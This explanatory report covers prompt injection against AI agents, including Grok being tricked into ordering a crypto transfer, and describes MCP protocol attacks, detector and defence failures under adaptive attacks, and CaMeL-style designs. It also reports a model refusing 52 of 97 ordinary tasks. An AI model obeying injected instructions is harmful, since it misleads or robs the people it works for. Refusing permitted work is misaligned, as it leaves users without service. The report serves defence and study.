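
Aim Security built a working demonstration of EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, before anyone published it. Microsoft found no evidence that criminals had used it. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which prompt injection caused "concrete data exfiltration" from a production system. That claim is doubtful, since Willison lists reports from as early as April 2023 of the same kind of flaw in other commercial products.

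### Harm that needs no outward channel

Willison uses the trifecta to explain data theft, but some other harms require only untrusted content and permission to do something damaging. A hostile email could lead the office assistant to delete a signed contract or change a supplier's bank details in the firm's accounts, without sending private data anywhere. Blocking unfamiliar websites would not stop the assistant from making a payment, because the request goes to the firm's own bank.

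Even an assistant that only answers questions can do harm if its user trusts the answers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test on a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The testers transferred €0.02 to an account and put hostile instructions in the payment's description. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the bank's assistant could deliver a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app. Vissers and Van hamme work for the security company that ran the test. They report a vulnerability, with no known victims.

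The Instagram takeovers of spring 2026 were possible because Meta's AI support tool could help locked-out users reset their passwords. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), the tool sent password-reset links to email addresses that did not belong to the accounts. Anyone who received a link could change the password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected, and dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May. SecurityWeek points out that the true number may be smaller, because Meta's count may include owners who had reset their own passwords.

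Meta says the support tool worked as intended and blames the attack on a bug in separate code, which failed to check that the address the person gave matched the one on file. If so, the attackers didn't need to trick a chatbot, as early reports said they had. It was still a confused deputy attack, because the support system used its own authority to change accounts for people who had no right to change them. There were so many victims because one tool could change so many accounts.

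### One deception, three sets of permissions

The following example uses invented figures to separate the effect of permissions from the effect of the attack. A firm has $150,000 in its bank account, and each year there is a 2% chance that an attack misleads its AI office assistant. That chance is the same under each of three sets of permissions.

With **drafts only**, the assistant prepares payments and the user makes them herself. If an attack works, she spots the false draft 95% of the time and loses $50 worth of working time. In the other 5% of cases, she pays a false invoice for $4,000.

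With **limited payments**, the assistant can pay a total of up to $1,000 a day, and only to suppliers the firm has paid before. An outside attacker can't receive money but can cause mistaken payments. In 90% of cases, the suppliers return the money, and sorting it out costs $100. In the other 10%, the firm loses $5,000, a full working week of payments.

With **full access**, the assistant can pay anyone any amount and read, send and delete anything in the user's mailbox. In 90% of cases, the attacker collects $4,000 on one false invoice. In the other 10%, the attacker empties the account and steals client correspondence, which costs the firm a further $100,000.

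Let *S* be the usual loss, *W* the worst loss, and *q* the chance of the worst loss once an attack has worked. The expected loss per year is

*p* × [(1 − *q*)*S* + *qW*].

| Permissions | Usual loss (*S*) | Worst loss (*W*) | Chance of worst loss (*q*) | Average loss per successful attack | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | $50 | $4,000 | 5% | $248 | $5 |
| Limited payments | $100 | $5,000 | 10% | $590 | $12 |
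| Full access | $4,000 | $250,000 | 10% | $28,600 | $572 |

The expected loss is about 48 times as high with full access as with limited payments. To get the same reduction from a more resistant model, the firm would have to cut the chance of deception from 2% to about 0.04%. Even then, the worst loss would be $250,000.

The result for full access depends heavily on the assumed 10% chance of a disaster. If that chance were 1%, the expected loss would fall to $129, which is still about 11 times the figure for limited payments. Keeping *p* fixed is also a simplification, because attackers may put more effort into an agent that can pay them more, which would widen the gap.

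The order of the first two rows is less certain. If the user approved drafts all day and began to miss half of the false ones, the drafts-only option would cost about $40 a year, more than the limited-payments option. A limit enforced by software can therefore be safer than relying on a person to check.

A limit on each payment, rather than on the day's total, would still let the assistant quickly empty the account by making 150 payments of $1,000. Restricting payments to known suppliers also fails if the assistant can edit the suppliers' bank details.

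### Credentials that outlast the task

The office assistant needs credentials to use the bank and the mailbox, and an attacker who steals them doesn't have to mislead the model. In August 2025, attackers stole credentials on a large scale belonging to customers of Salesloft Drift, an AI chat agent for sales teams. Many had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. The connection used OAuth tokens, which let one program use an account in another without the password.

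*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 August until at least 18 August, attackers used stolen tokens to export large amounts of data, which they then searched for passwords and cloud access keys that could get them into other systems. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected (The Hacker News, 2025). The theft could reach so many organisations because a single supplier held tokens for all of them.

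The attackers also had tokens for Drift's email integration and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Larsen and colleagues emphasise that the tokens could open only accounts connected to Drift, not other accounts in the same company. The more mailboxes a firm had connected, the more it therefore exposed.

According to Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025), a stolen token can give a thief persistent access without a password or multi-factor authentication. The tokens in this case worked until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked them on 20 August. Shorter-lived access tokens would have helped only a little, because the attackers had also stolen the refresh tokens that programs use to get new access tokens.

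Shared service accounts create a similar risk inside one firm. If the office assistant and the payroll program log in as the same user, an attacker who manipulates the assistant may be able to change salaries too. The log would show the shared account's name, so the firm would struggle to tell which program made the change.

### Agents that act on each other's output

In a May 2026 theft, a link between two agents turned a harmless reply into a payment. Grok, xAI's chatbot, answers posts on the social network X. Bankr is an agent that takes instructions through X to transfer cryptocurrency. It automatically creates a wallet for each account that interacts with it, including Grok's.

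An attacker posted an encoded message to Grok. According to the reconstruction in CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, Grok decoded the message in a public reply addressed to Bankr's bot. Bankr treated the reply as an order from the wallet's owner and transferred three billion DRB tokens. Decoding a message is harmless in a chatbot that can only reply with text, so testing Grok alone might not have revealed any danger.

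The tokens were worth about $174,000 at the time, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at $150,000 to $200,000 and classifies the harm as realised. The OECD monitor overstated the losses from Zscaler's fake documentation page, but in this case Bankr confirmed the transfer and attributed it to prompt injection.

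Before the theft, the attacker gave Grok's wallet a membership token that, according to BeInCrypto, activated Bankr's full transfer capabilities. An outsider could therefore expand what the agent was able to do. Bankr's founder said that an earlier version had ignored replies from Grok to prevent this kind of chain, and that the company lost this protection when it rewrote the software.

The theft was worse because the attacker acted quickly and the transfers were irreversible. The attacker soon moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them, and deleted the X profile within minutes. A bank can sometimes freeze or recall a payment, but nobody can cancel a completed blockchain transfer. Bankr says about 80% of the money came back. A group representing DRB holders disputes Bankr's account. It says the attacker offered to return the money only after the community had obtained the attacker's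 personal details, which would mean the recovery depended on identifying the thief.

The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks* (2026) reports another loss later that month of at least $170,000 from 14 wallets, which Bankr promised to repay. The method it describes is so similar to the earlier one that the article may have merged the two incidents.

### Acting without confirmation

Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic browser extension that can use websites where the user is already logged in. In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security disclosed a flaw in the extension whose severity depended on one setting. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the extension did not check whether a click on Anthropic's site came from a person. Another extension with permission to run scripts on that site could fake a click and start one of nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's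 Gmail, latest Google document or calendar.

By default, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in this mode, or "high" on the standard severity scale. If the user had turned on "Act without asking", the task ran without approval, and Manifold raised the rating to 9.6, or "critical". The faked click and the accounts within reach were the same in both modes.

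The faked click starts a prompt that Anthropic wrote, so this attack is closer to the compiler and billing file cases than to indirect prompt injection, which is how Manifold classes it. The choice of model made no difference. Manifold demonstrated the trigger, but not that an attacker could collect the user's mail afterwards. An extension needs access to Anthropic's site to exploit the flaw, so Constantin's (2026) claim in *AI agent security* that any extension the user installs could do so is too broad.

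In May, after an earlier flaw, Anthropic stopped other extensions from sending Claude arbitrary text and restricted them to the nine tasks. That reduced what an attacker could do, although the faked click still worked. Anthropic closed Manifold's report, saying an earlier one already covered the problem, and had not released a patch by 14 July.

### What tighter permissions cost

An assistant with no access to mail or money would be safe from most of these attacks, but it couldn't do the job. Recovering a locked Instagram account could take weeks, according to a security blog quoted by Krebs on Security (2026), so Meta gave its support tool power over accounts. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* notes that the tool performed actions that had previously required a human. Meta switched the tool off after the breach, so people who were genuinely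 locked out also lost access to it.

Microsoft's response to EchoLeak reportedly included an option to stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. Reddy and Gujral acknowledge that this makes Copilot less useful, because it may ignore relevant information, but they don't measure how much work it would fail to complete. Asking users to confirm an agent's actions also has a drawback, because it interrupts them. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic has made auto mode the default for its coding agent, Claude Code, on several subscription plans. In this mode, the agent asks for approval less often.

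In the invented example, full access adds about $560 a year to the expected loss compared with limited payments. If full access saved the user one hour a week, and her time cost the firm $30 an hour, the time saved would be worth $1,560 a year. The firm would therefore gain about $1,000 a year on average by granting full access. But a small firm that could not survive a $250,000 loss has good reason not to base its decision on the average.

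The firm may also be able to keep most of the benefit without taking that risk. If 45 of its 50 monthly invoices come from existing suppliers and fit within the daily limit, the user has to handle only five herself. Under the same limits, a firm that buys from new suppliers every day would have to handle many more by hand. Either firm could estimate this extra work before setting the limits by counting how many of last year's invoices would have fallen outside them.

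## What stateless transport changes and what it leaves exposed

On 28 July 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects many agents to their tools, released a revision that makes the protocol stateless. Each request now contains everything a server needs to process it, and the server keeps no protocol session between requests. The revision ends session hijacking attacks. It does not stop prompt injection, memory poisoning or compromised tools, because those attacks use valid messages and MCP does not check what the messages mean.

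### One tool call before and after

Under the previous revision (November 2025), an application had to send an `initialize` request with its protocol version, name and capabilities before it could call a remote tool. A server that used sessions replied with a session ID, which the application had to repeat in a header on every later request. The new revision drops both the `initialize` exchange and the session header.

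The table shows the same call, a search for otters, in both revisions. The example comes from the Model Context Protocol blog, and Google's *Scaling AI agent infrastructure with the MCP stateless updates* gives a version with the full metadata.

| | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests before the tool call | `initialize`, which returns a session ID | None |
| MCP headers | `Mcp-Session-Id: 1868a90c-3a3f-4f5b` | `MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28`, `Mcp-Method: tools/call`, `Mcp-Name: search` |
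| Body | Tool name and search term | Tool name and search term, plus the protocol version and the application's capabilities and name |
| Copies of the server that can answer | The one that issued the session ID, or any with access to a shared session store | Any |

The last row shows the main reason for the change. A busy remote server runs as many identical copies, and a load balancer distributes requests among them. With sessions, the operator had to route each application's requests back to the copy that held its session, or keep the sessions in a store that all the copies could read.

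Clients had also never agreed on what a session was. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) reports that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop applications opened one at launch and web applications typically opened one per page load. A server that kept a shopping cart for each session might lose the cart before the next call, or share it among every conversation in the window.

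Sessions also made applications request tool lists repeatedly, because a server could offer different tools in each session. An agent that started 20 subagents, each with access to the same five servers, might have made 100 requests. Lists are no longer allowed to vary by connection, so the agent can make five requests and share the results.

A server can still keep data between calls. When the model calls a tool that creates something, the server returns an identifier called a handle, and the model passes the handle back in later calls. The office assistant's payment server might return a handle for a batch of draft payments, and the assistant would include it whenever it added a payment to the batch. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the protocol does not define handles. A handle appears in a message as an ordinary string among the tool's arguments.

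### Attacks that no longer work

In session hijacking, an attacker obtains another user's session ID. The Model Context Protocol guidance for the November 2025 revision describes how the attacker could use it to impersonate the victim if the server checked nothing else. The attacker could also inject text by sending a hostile event to one copy of the server under the victim's session ID. That copy would put the event in a queue shared with the other copies, and one of them would deliver it to the victim's application as a response.

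Neither attack works on a server that uses only the new revision, because that revision has no session IDs to steal. The maintainers also removed the feature for resuming broken response streams, which the guidance had named as a way to deliver injected text.

It is hard to tell how many servers this makes safer. The old rules already forbade servers to use sessions for authentication, so impersonation worked only where a developer had broken them. That was evidently an easy mistake, since Alexander reports that the official Python library looked up sessions by ID without checking that the request came from the user who had created the session. Alexander also describes a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen open-source servers, in which a language model classified 90% as not using session IDs in their own code. Some of those servers may still have been vulnerable to hijacking, because a library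 may have handled the IDs for them.

The new rules also limit when a server can ask the user for a confirmation or a missing detail that a tool needs partway through a call. The server may ask only while handling a request from the application, so every prompt follows from something the user or her agent started. Earlier revisions recommended this but did not require it.

The new headers help firms that route their agents' traffic through a gateway. Each request includes the tool's name in a header, and servers reject requests whose headers and body don't match. A gateway can therefore block a payment tool by name without reading the rest of the message. Explicit arguments also make individual calls easier to review. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts MCP, points out that a reviewer no longer has to work out which settings an earlier call left in place.

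### What the authorisation changes add

An MCP application may log in to many services, each of which relies on an authorisation server to issue credentials. In a mix-up attack, an attacker who runs one of these servers tries to make the application send it a login code that an honest server issued. Authorisation servers should now identify themselves in an `iss` field in each response. If the field is present, the application must compare it with the identity of the expected server, and Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* explains that the application rejects the response if they differ.

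Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* acknowledges that this gives no protection when the honest server leaves the field out. The maintainers expect a future revision to make applications reject responses without the field. According to the protocol's list of changes, applications must also store their client credentials separately for each authorisation server and never reuse them with another.

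These checks establish who issued a login, but not whether the service behind it is trustworthy or whether a stranger's email led the assistant to use it.

### A hostile email in a valid tool result

Suppose the office assistant's mail tool runs on a remote MCP server, and a stranger has emailed the user false bank details for a supplier. The application's request for unread mail contains the correct protocol version, application capabilities, tool name and user access token.

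One copy of the server checks the token, opens the mailbox and returns a result marked `complete`, with the email in a text field. The application matches the result to its request by ID, and the scaffold adds the text to the context. Every message so far has met the specification. The attack begins only when the model reads the email and treats the stranger's claim as true.

The Model Context Protocol specification has two short provisions about content: servers must "sanitize tool outputs", and applications should validate results before passing them to the model. It doesn't define either task for ordinary language, which developers can't escape as they would database input. Declaring a format for a tool's output helps with narrow data. A temperature field that accepts only numbers can't contain a false claim about a supplier's bank, but the body of an email has to accept any text.

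MCP also lacks a standard label for text from outside parties. A result can include annotations for its intended audience, its priority and when it last changed, but not for trust. In spring 2026, the MCP working group on annotations listed a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels as a draft, and had not decided whether tool responses should have such annotations. A well-behaved mail server could use a trust label to warn the scaffold about outside text, but a malicious server could label its own text as trusted.

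### A poisoned note in a valid payment request

Suppose the false bank details are already in the assistant's memory when a genuine invoice arrives. The scaffold usually retrieves them from its own files without an MCP message, so the protocol's rules don't apply.

The model then writes a payment call with the account number from the note. The application sends it as a complete request with the user's valid token. The payment server can check that she has permission to make payments and that the account number has the right number of digits, but not whether she or a stranger supplied the number. If the memory store is an MCP server, the note arrives as a tool result, and its format is as valid as the email's was.

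Stateless transport doesn't remove injected text, because applications can still remember the results of earlier calls. The Model Context Protocol specification only forbids servers to rely on earlier requests for context, even when they came over the same connection. Under the old revision, ChatGPT started a new session for every tool call, but text from one call could still remain in the conversation and influence the next.

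### A false answer from a genuine server

In a third case, an attacker has taken over the server that holds the firm's supplier records. The assistant's request for a supplier's account number reaches the right address with a valid token, but the server returns the attacker's account number in the correct format.

Nothing in the protocol gives the application a reason to reject this reply. Servers should include their name and version in each result, but the Model Context Protocol documentation for the Python library describes this information as "self-reported and unverified" and says developers should never use it for security. Verifying it would not help here, because the reply does come from the firm's usual server.

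The attacker can also put instructions in error messages. Applications should pass a tool's errors to the model so it can correct its request. Alexander recommends that servers return errors that help the model recover, for example by telling it to create a new basket when the old one has expired. A hostile instruction in an error message might look like ordinary troubleshooting.

The server can also ask the user for information, but under the rule on prompts, an attacker must wait until the assistant next calls the tool. The prompt then appears during a task the user started, which may make it more convincing than one that appears when no task is running.

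### Where state remains

"Stateless" describes the exchange between an application and a server. The agent and its tools still store information in several places, and hostile content can remain in any of them after the request ends.

| Where | What it may contain | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Model's context | Emails, web pages, tool results, handles | Until the conversation ends or the scaffold drops the text |
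| Memory store | Notes from earlier sessions | Until someone deletes the note and its copies |
| Data behind handles | Shopping carts, browser sessions, draft payments | As long as the server's operator allows |
| Caches | Tool lists and documents | Until the application or gateway replaces its copy |
| Installed code | Skills and local MCP servers | Until someone removes the code and its settings |

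The revision affects installed code least. Local MCP servers that communicate directly with the application never used the session header. A malicious one still runs with the application's privileges and can read the user's files without sending an MCP message.

### Handles that pass through the conversation

A session ID stayed in a header, where the model didn't see it, but a handle is part of the conversation. Alexander expects handles to end up in chat logs, subagents' instructions and text that users copy elsewhere. If the server doesn't check who is asking, anyone who finds a handle may be able to open the data behind it.

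The Model Context Protocol security guide calls this state handle hijacking. Servers that require a login must verify every request and must not treat possession of a handle as authentication. They should also generate handles at random, record which user each handle belongs to, and reject a handle sent by anyone else.

Because that last safeguard is only a recommendation, a server could verify that the caller is a customer, then give them access to another customer's data, without breaking either mandatory rule on handles. The specification also requires "proper access controls", which should prevent this, but it doesn't define them.

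Some servers have no login, so anyone who has the handle has access. Alexander therefore recommends giving each handle a limited lifetime and at least 128 bits of secure randomness, which makes guessing it impractical.

Backslash Security, a security vendor, wrote before the release that handle hijacking replaces session hijacking and that anyone with the string can gain access, but this is true only if the server fails to check the caller. Alexander compares a handle to the ID of a Google document, which appears in the web address but doesn't let a stranger open a private file. That comparison is fair for a server that follows the recommendation.

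Tying a handle to its user does not stop a misled agent from adding a false payment to that user's batch, because the agent acts through the user's own account and handle.

### State that the application carries for the server

When a server needs the user to confirm something partway through a call, it sends the question, ends its reply and waits for a new request. It may include a block of data called `requestState`, which the application returns with the user's answer so that any copy of the server can finish the job. The application must return the block without reading or changing it, but a malicious or compromised one could alter it.

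Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) therefore requires servers to treat the block as attacker-controlled. If the block affects permissions, access to data or business logic, the server must protect it cryptographically and reject any version that fails verification.

The maintainers' own announcement of the release candidate shows how easily a developer could miss this. In its example, a server asks the user to confirm the deletion of three files, and the accompanying `requestState` decodes to a plain list of those files with no cryptographic protection. The example is only an illustration, but developers often copy such code, and a server built that way couldn't detect an application that changed the list after the user had agreed.

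Servers should also put the user's identity, an expiry time and details of the original request inside the protected block. These limit reuse but don't fully prevent it, so a server that must perform an action only once, such as redeeming a voucher, still has to keep its own record of what it has processed.

### Cached tool lists

Every tool list now comes with a time limit and a public or private scope. The specification's example sets the limit at five minutes. Model Context Protocol's *TTL for list results* describes the limit as an estimate, because a server may change its tools before it expires.

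If an operator discovers a hostile tool description and removes it, an application may keep using its cached copy until the cache's time limit runs out. Caching can also delay the arrival of a description that has just turned hostile, but a few minutes' delay is little protection. The cache's scope could matter more, because a gateway may store a public tool list and give it to all its users. One poisoned list could then reach many agents without any of them contacting the server.

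An incorrect scope can expose information even without an attack. *List TTL Migration*, which documents a third-party library, warns that a list marked public may reach people with different logins. A server whose tools depend on the user must mark its lists private. The scope is only a hint, so the server still has to check permissions on every call. Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints* shows that the official Python library defaults to cautious settings, with a time limit of zero and a private scope.

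The rule against varying tool lists by connection is less useful to security reviewers than it sounds, because lists may still depend on the user's login so that people see only the tools they have permission to use. A malicious operator could use this to show a harmless list to a reviewer's account and a poisoned one to a customer's. The operator could also break the rule, since the protocol cannot enforce it.

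### Checks that relied on sessions

Some developers had used session IDs for their own security tasks. In Alexander's survey, 0.5% of servers tied login data to the session ID, for example by recording which user owned a session. Alexander considers that record unnecessary once a server authenticates every request, but suggests reviewing the migrated code because it handles logins.

However, Mohiuddin observes in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that some servers answer tool calls without verifying authentication. Moving such a server to the new revision would remove its session IDs and leave it open to anyone who could reach it.

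Other operators had used session IDs to limit how many requests a client could make or to group related log entries. They now need to use the user's account or a separate identifier. The maintainers have standardised the names of fields that let an investigator follow a tool call from the application to the server and any service it contacts. This would help the firm trace a false payment back to the call that made it, but the firm would still need the agent's own records to find the email or note that misled the model.

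### Who is responsible for security

Akamai, a network and security company, studied the revision before its release and concluded that it eliminates session hijacking and unsolicited prompts but leaves critical security boundaries "entirely up to the developers". SiliconANGLE described this as a tradeoff in which developers take over decisions that "the protocol used to enforce".

The old Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, from November 2025, stated that MCP could not enforce its security principles at the protocol level. Its rules about session IDs were instructions to developers, just as the new rules about handles are. The US National Security Agency had already concluded in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) that secure behaviour depends on careful implementation, clearer specifications and good validation tools.

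Akamai also predicts phishing through interactive interfaces. An extension called MCP Apps lets a server display a web page inside the agent's application. The application runs the page in a sandbox and can review its template beforehand, but the page can still ask the user for a password, so Akamai's concern is reasonable. Its concern and Backslash's warning about handles remain predictions, since both companies wrote before the final version came out.

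### Systems that still use sessions

Model Context Protocol (2026) announced on release day that the official libraries for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# supported the new revision. It also reported nearly half a billion downloads a month across its main libraries. That figure covers MCP as a whole, so it can't be used to estimate how many systems have moved to the stateless version.

Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains that installing version 2 of the TypeScript library doesn't switch a system to the new protocol unless the developer opts in. Servers that depend on sessions can also stay on the old revision until their developers have replaced those sessions with handles.

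An application that works with both revisions uses whichever one each server supports. The office assistant might therefore send stateless requests to its mail server while keeping a session with its payment server. The firm would still have to protect the payment server's session IDs and check how the mail server handles its new identifiers.

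## Defences against injected instructions and what they cost

MCP will carry a hostile email to the office assistant as a valid message, so protection has to come from the model, the software around it or the person using it. Training and filtering make successful attacks rarer but don't eliminate them. Restrictions enforced in ordinary code can rule out some attacks, but they usually also stop the agent from finishing some of its legitimate tasks.

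### Training the model to rank instructions

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions by source, with tool results last. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define this ranking with sets. Let *B*₀ be all possible responses, and let *C*ᵢ be the responses that satisfy the *i*-th source's instructions, counting from the top. Then

*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if any response is in both sets, and otherwise *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁.

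In words, the model follows a lower-ranked instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranked one.

Each training task gives the model a high-ranked instruction that a short program can check, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model writes a lower-ranked message meant to make the first model break the rule, then tests and revises it. The first model gets a reward when the program confirms that it kept the rule. Some tasks penalise needless refusals, so the first model can't do well by refusing every message that contains the word "password".

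Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini this way. Its average score for respecting the ranking rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. Against human attackers who adapted to the model, its score rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so they still succeeded about 12% of the time. The training did little harm to the model's other abilities. Its science and mathematics scores held steady, but the share of chat comparisons it won against an older model fell from 71% to 66%.

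The set definition also doesn't exclude injected instructions that are compatible with the user's. Suppose the user asks the assistant to bill a client, and an email says to send a copy of every bill to another address. The assistant can do both, so the definition alone would let the email's instruction through. OpenAI's separate rule that tool results have no authority by default closes this gap only if the model recognises the instruction as coming from a tool result. Ranking gives even less protection against a poisoned tool description, because tool definitions belong to the system message, which ranks highest.

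### Training against an attacker that improves

A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks may learn to resist only those. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's attempt to avoid this by training an attacking model and several defending models together. The attacker can change one tool result or a few unimportant files, and it gets a reward if the defender does something harmful, such as sending out private data. The defender gets a reward for resisting and for finishing the user's task, so refusing everything is a poor strategy. As the defenders improve, the attacker has to find new methods, and these become the next training examples.

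OpenAI used as much computing power for this as for some of its largest reinforcement-learning runs. It has used earlier versions of GPT-Red to train every production model since GPT-5.2, and GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, GPT-Red found working attacks in more cases than the human participants did. It also successfully attacked every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model so far, but write that robustness "remains far from solved".

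The attacker in this training can't alter how a tool works or edit the user's standing instructions to the agent. These limits are realistic for a stranger who sends an email, but they exclude a malicious tool supplier, so the training may give less protection to an agent with a poisoned tool installed.

A model that is wary of attacks may also refuse legitimate work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 ordinary office, banking, messaging and travel tasks that contained no attack. The researchers suspect that the model associated the well-known test environment with attacks, in which case it would refuse less often in real use.

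### Detectors for inputs and actions

A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that looks for attacks. Input detectors such as PIGuard read each tool result before the agent does and remove or flag anything that resembles an injection. They are easy to add because they don't require changes to the agent.

Defences can make agents much less able to do ordinary work. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared how many tasks agents completed with and without a defence when nobody was attacking them. PIGuard and a similar detector from the company Protect AI cut the number by between a quarter and a half on every model tested, because they also removed harmless text that the agent needed. For example, such a filter might remove a genuine invoice that says "please pay by Friday" before an office assistant can read it.

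Other detectors check the agent's next action. MELON, for example, runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless instruction to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from the tool results and not from the user. This can catch an attack whose wording looks innocent, but it requires a second run of the model.

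Developers have also proposed reading the model's reasoning for signs of manipulation. Dziemian and colleagues point out that reasoning records are long and complex, and that the companies offering the strongest models usually don't show them to users in full. A firm that buys its assistant from one of these companies may be able to check only the tool calls and the final answer.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

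Most of these defences performed well when their designers tested them on fixed lists of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. The designers had originally reported attack success rates near zero for most of the 12, but the adapted attacks succeeded in more than 90% of test cases against most of the 12.

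Every type of defence in the study had failures. The failure rate of two methods that rearrange or mark the text in the prompt rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. The rate for MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, rose from 2% to 96%. Three of four input detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. MELON failed in 76% of cases when the attack was designed without knowledge of it, and in 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. On a subset of the tests, human attackers as a group succeeded in every scenario, while an automated search succeeded in 69%.

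These results apply to a determined attacker with plenty of computing power and, in some tests, direct feedback from the detector. Someone sending one email to a stranger's assistant has neither. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. They also argue that training can give real robustness if it generates new attacks as it goes. *IH-Challenge* and GPT-Red both do this, so MetaSecAlign's failure doesn't show that they would fail as badly.

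AutoDojo tests a more realistic attacker that needs fewer resources. A language model proposes an injection, is told only whether it worked, and tries again, with six rounds for each target. Ma and colleagues ran it against ten defences. The table gives the share of test cases in which an agent running GPT-4o-mini carried out the attacker's task.

| Defence | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|
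| PIGuard (input detector) | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI (input detector) | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter (removes suspicious text) | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT (limits the agent's actions, with a model as judge) | 2.6% | 6.4% |

AutoDojo succeeded in 52.4% of cases with no defence, so even the detectors that let attacks through helped. GPT-4o-mini is an old, weak model, and the rates were lower on better ones. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose only from zero to 4.6%.

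The risk also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues sorted tasks into three kinds. A fully specified request states the action and every detail. A second kind names the action but leaves details to a document, as in "pay the bill in this file". The most open kind leaves the choice of action to the agent as well, as in "do everything on my to-do list". With PIGuard in place, AutoDojo succeeded on 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the most open ones. When the agent is looking for things to do, an attacker can present the harmful action as another item on the list, so it no longer has to look like an instruction. The office assistant's user could therefore lower her risk by asking it to pay two named suppliers instead of "any invoices due this week", but she would then have to read some of the mail herself.

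### CaMeL: planning before reading

Other designs assume that a hostile email will sometimes deceive the model, so they limit what the model can do when that happens. The best known is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced in 2025. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to split the agent into two models, one that can act and one that reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains clearly how CaMeL works.

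Suppose the user asks the office assistant to pay this month's invoice from the firm's paper supplier.

1. The planner is a model that sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but none of the mail. It writes a short program to fetch the supplier's latest invoice, extract the amount, look up the supplier's account number in the firm's records and make the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It calls the mail tool and stores the email as a variable that the planner never sees.
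3. The interpreter passes the email to a second model and asks for the amount. This model has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, in this case a number.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. The amount came out of the email, so it keeps the email's label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a piece of code that looks at the call's arguments and their labels and then allows or refuses it.

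An instruction in the email to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger may mislead the second model. But that model can only return a number, and the program has no step that forwards mail. The attacker can't add one, because the planner finished the program before the email was opened.

The labels deal with a different attack, in which the email supplies a false value without changing the plan. If the planner had taken the account number from the invoice, the program would pay whatever account the email named. A policy can prevent this by blocking payments to account numbers that came from an email.

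It is hard to write a policy that stops the attacks and still lets the work through. Nikolaou and colleagues give this example of a rule for payments:

AG(payment ⇒ ¬(recipient tainted ∨ amount tainted)).

"AG" means that the rule must hold at every point in every possible run of the program, and "tainted" means that a value came from an untrusted source. The rule would block the false account number, but it would also stop the assistant from paying any ordinary invoice, because the amount always comes from the supplier's email. The firm could allow tainted amounts up to a limit, but then a false amount below the limit would go through.

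CaMeL checks its policies as the program runs, so it may find a problem only after completing several steps. Nikolaou and colleagues designed CaMeLoT to check the whole program beforehand. It translates the program into a map of everything that could happen, and a standard verifier searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. If the verifier finds one, the planner receives a description of it and can rewrite the program. None of the agent's tools have run yet, so there is nothing to undo. CaMeLoT simplifies loops to keep the map finite, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan. It also can't check rules that depend on values unknown until the program runs, so CaMeL still has to check those.

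An agent that works for hours may add its own steps after it starts. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats authorising those steps as a separate problem from checking the initial plan.

### What CaMeL costs

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original version of CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the injections it was designed to stop succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as the undefended agent.

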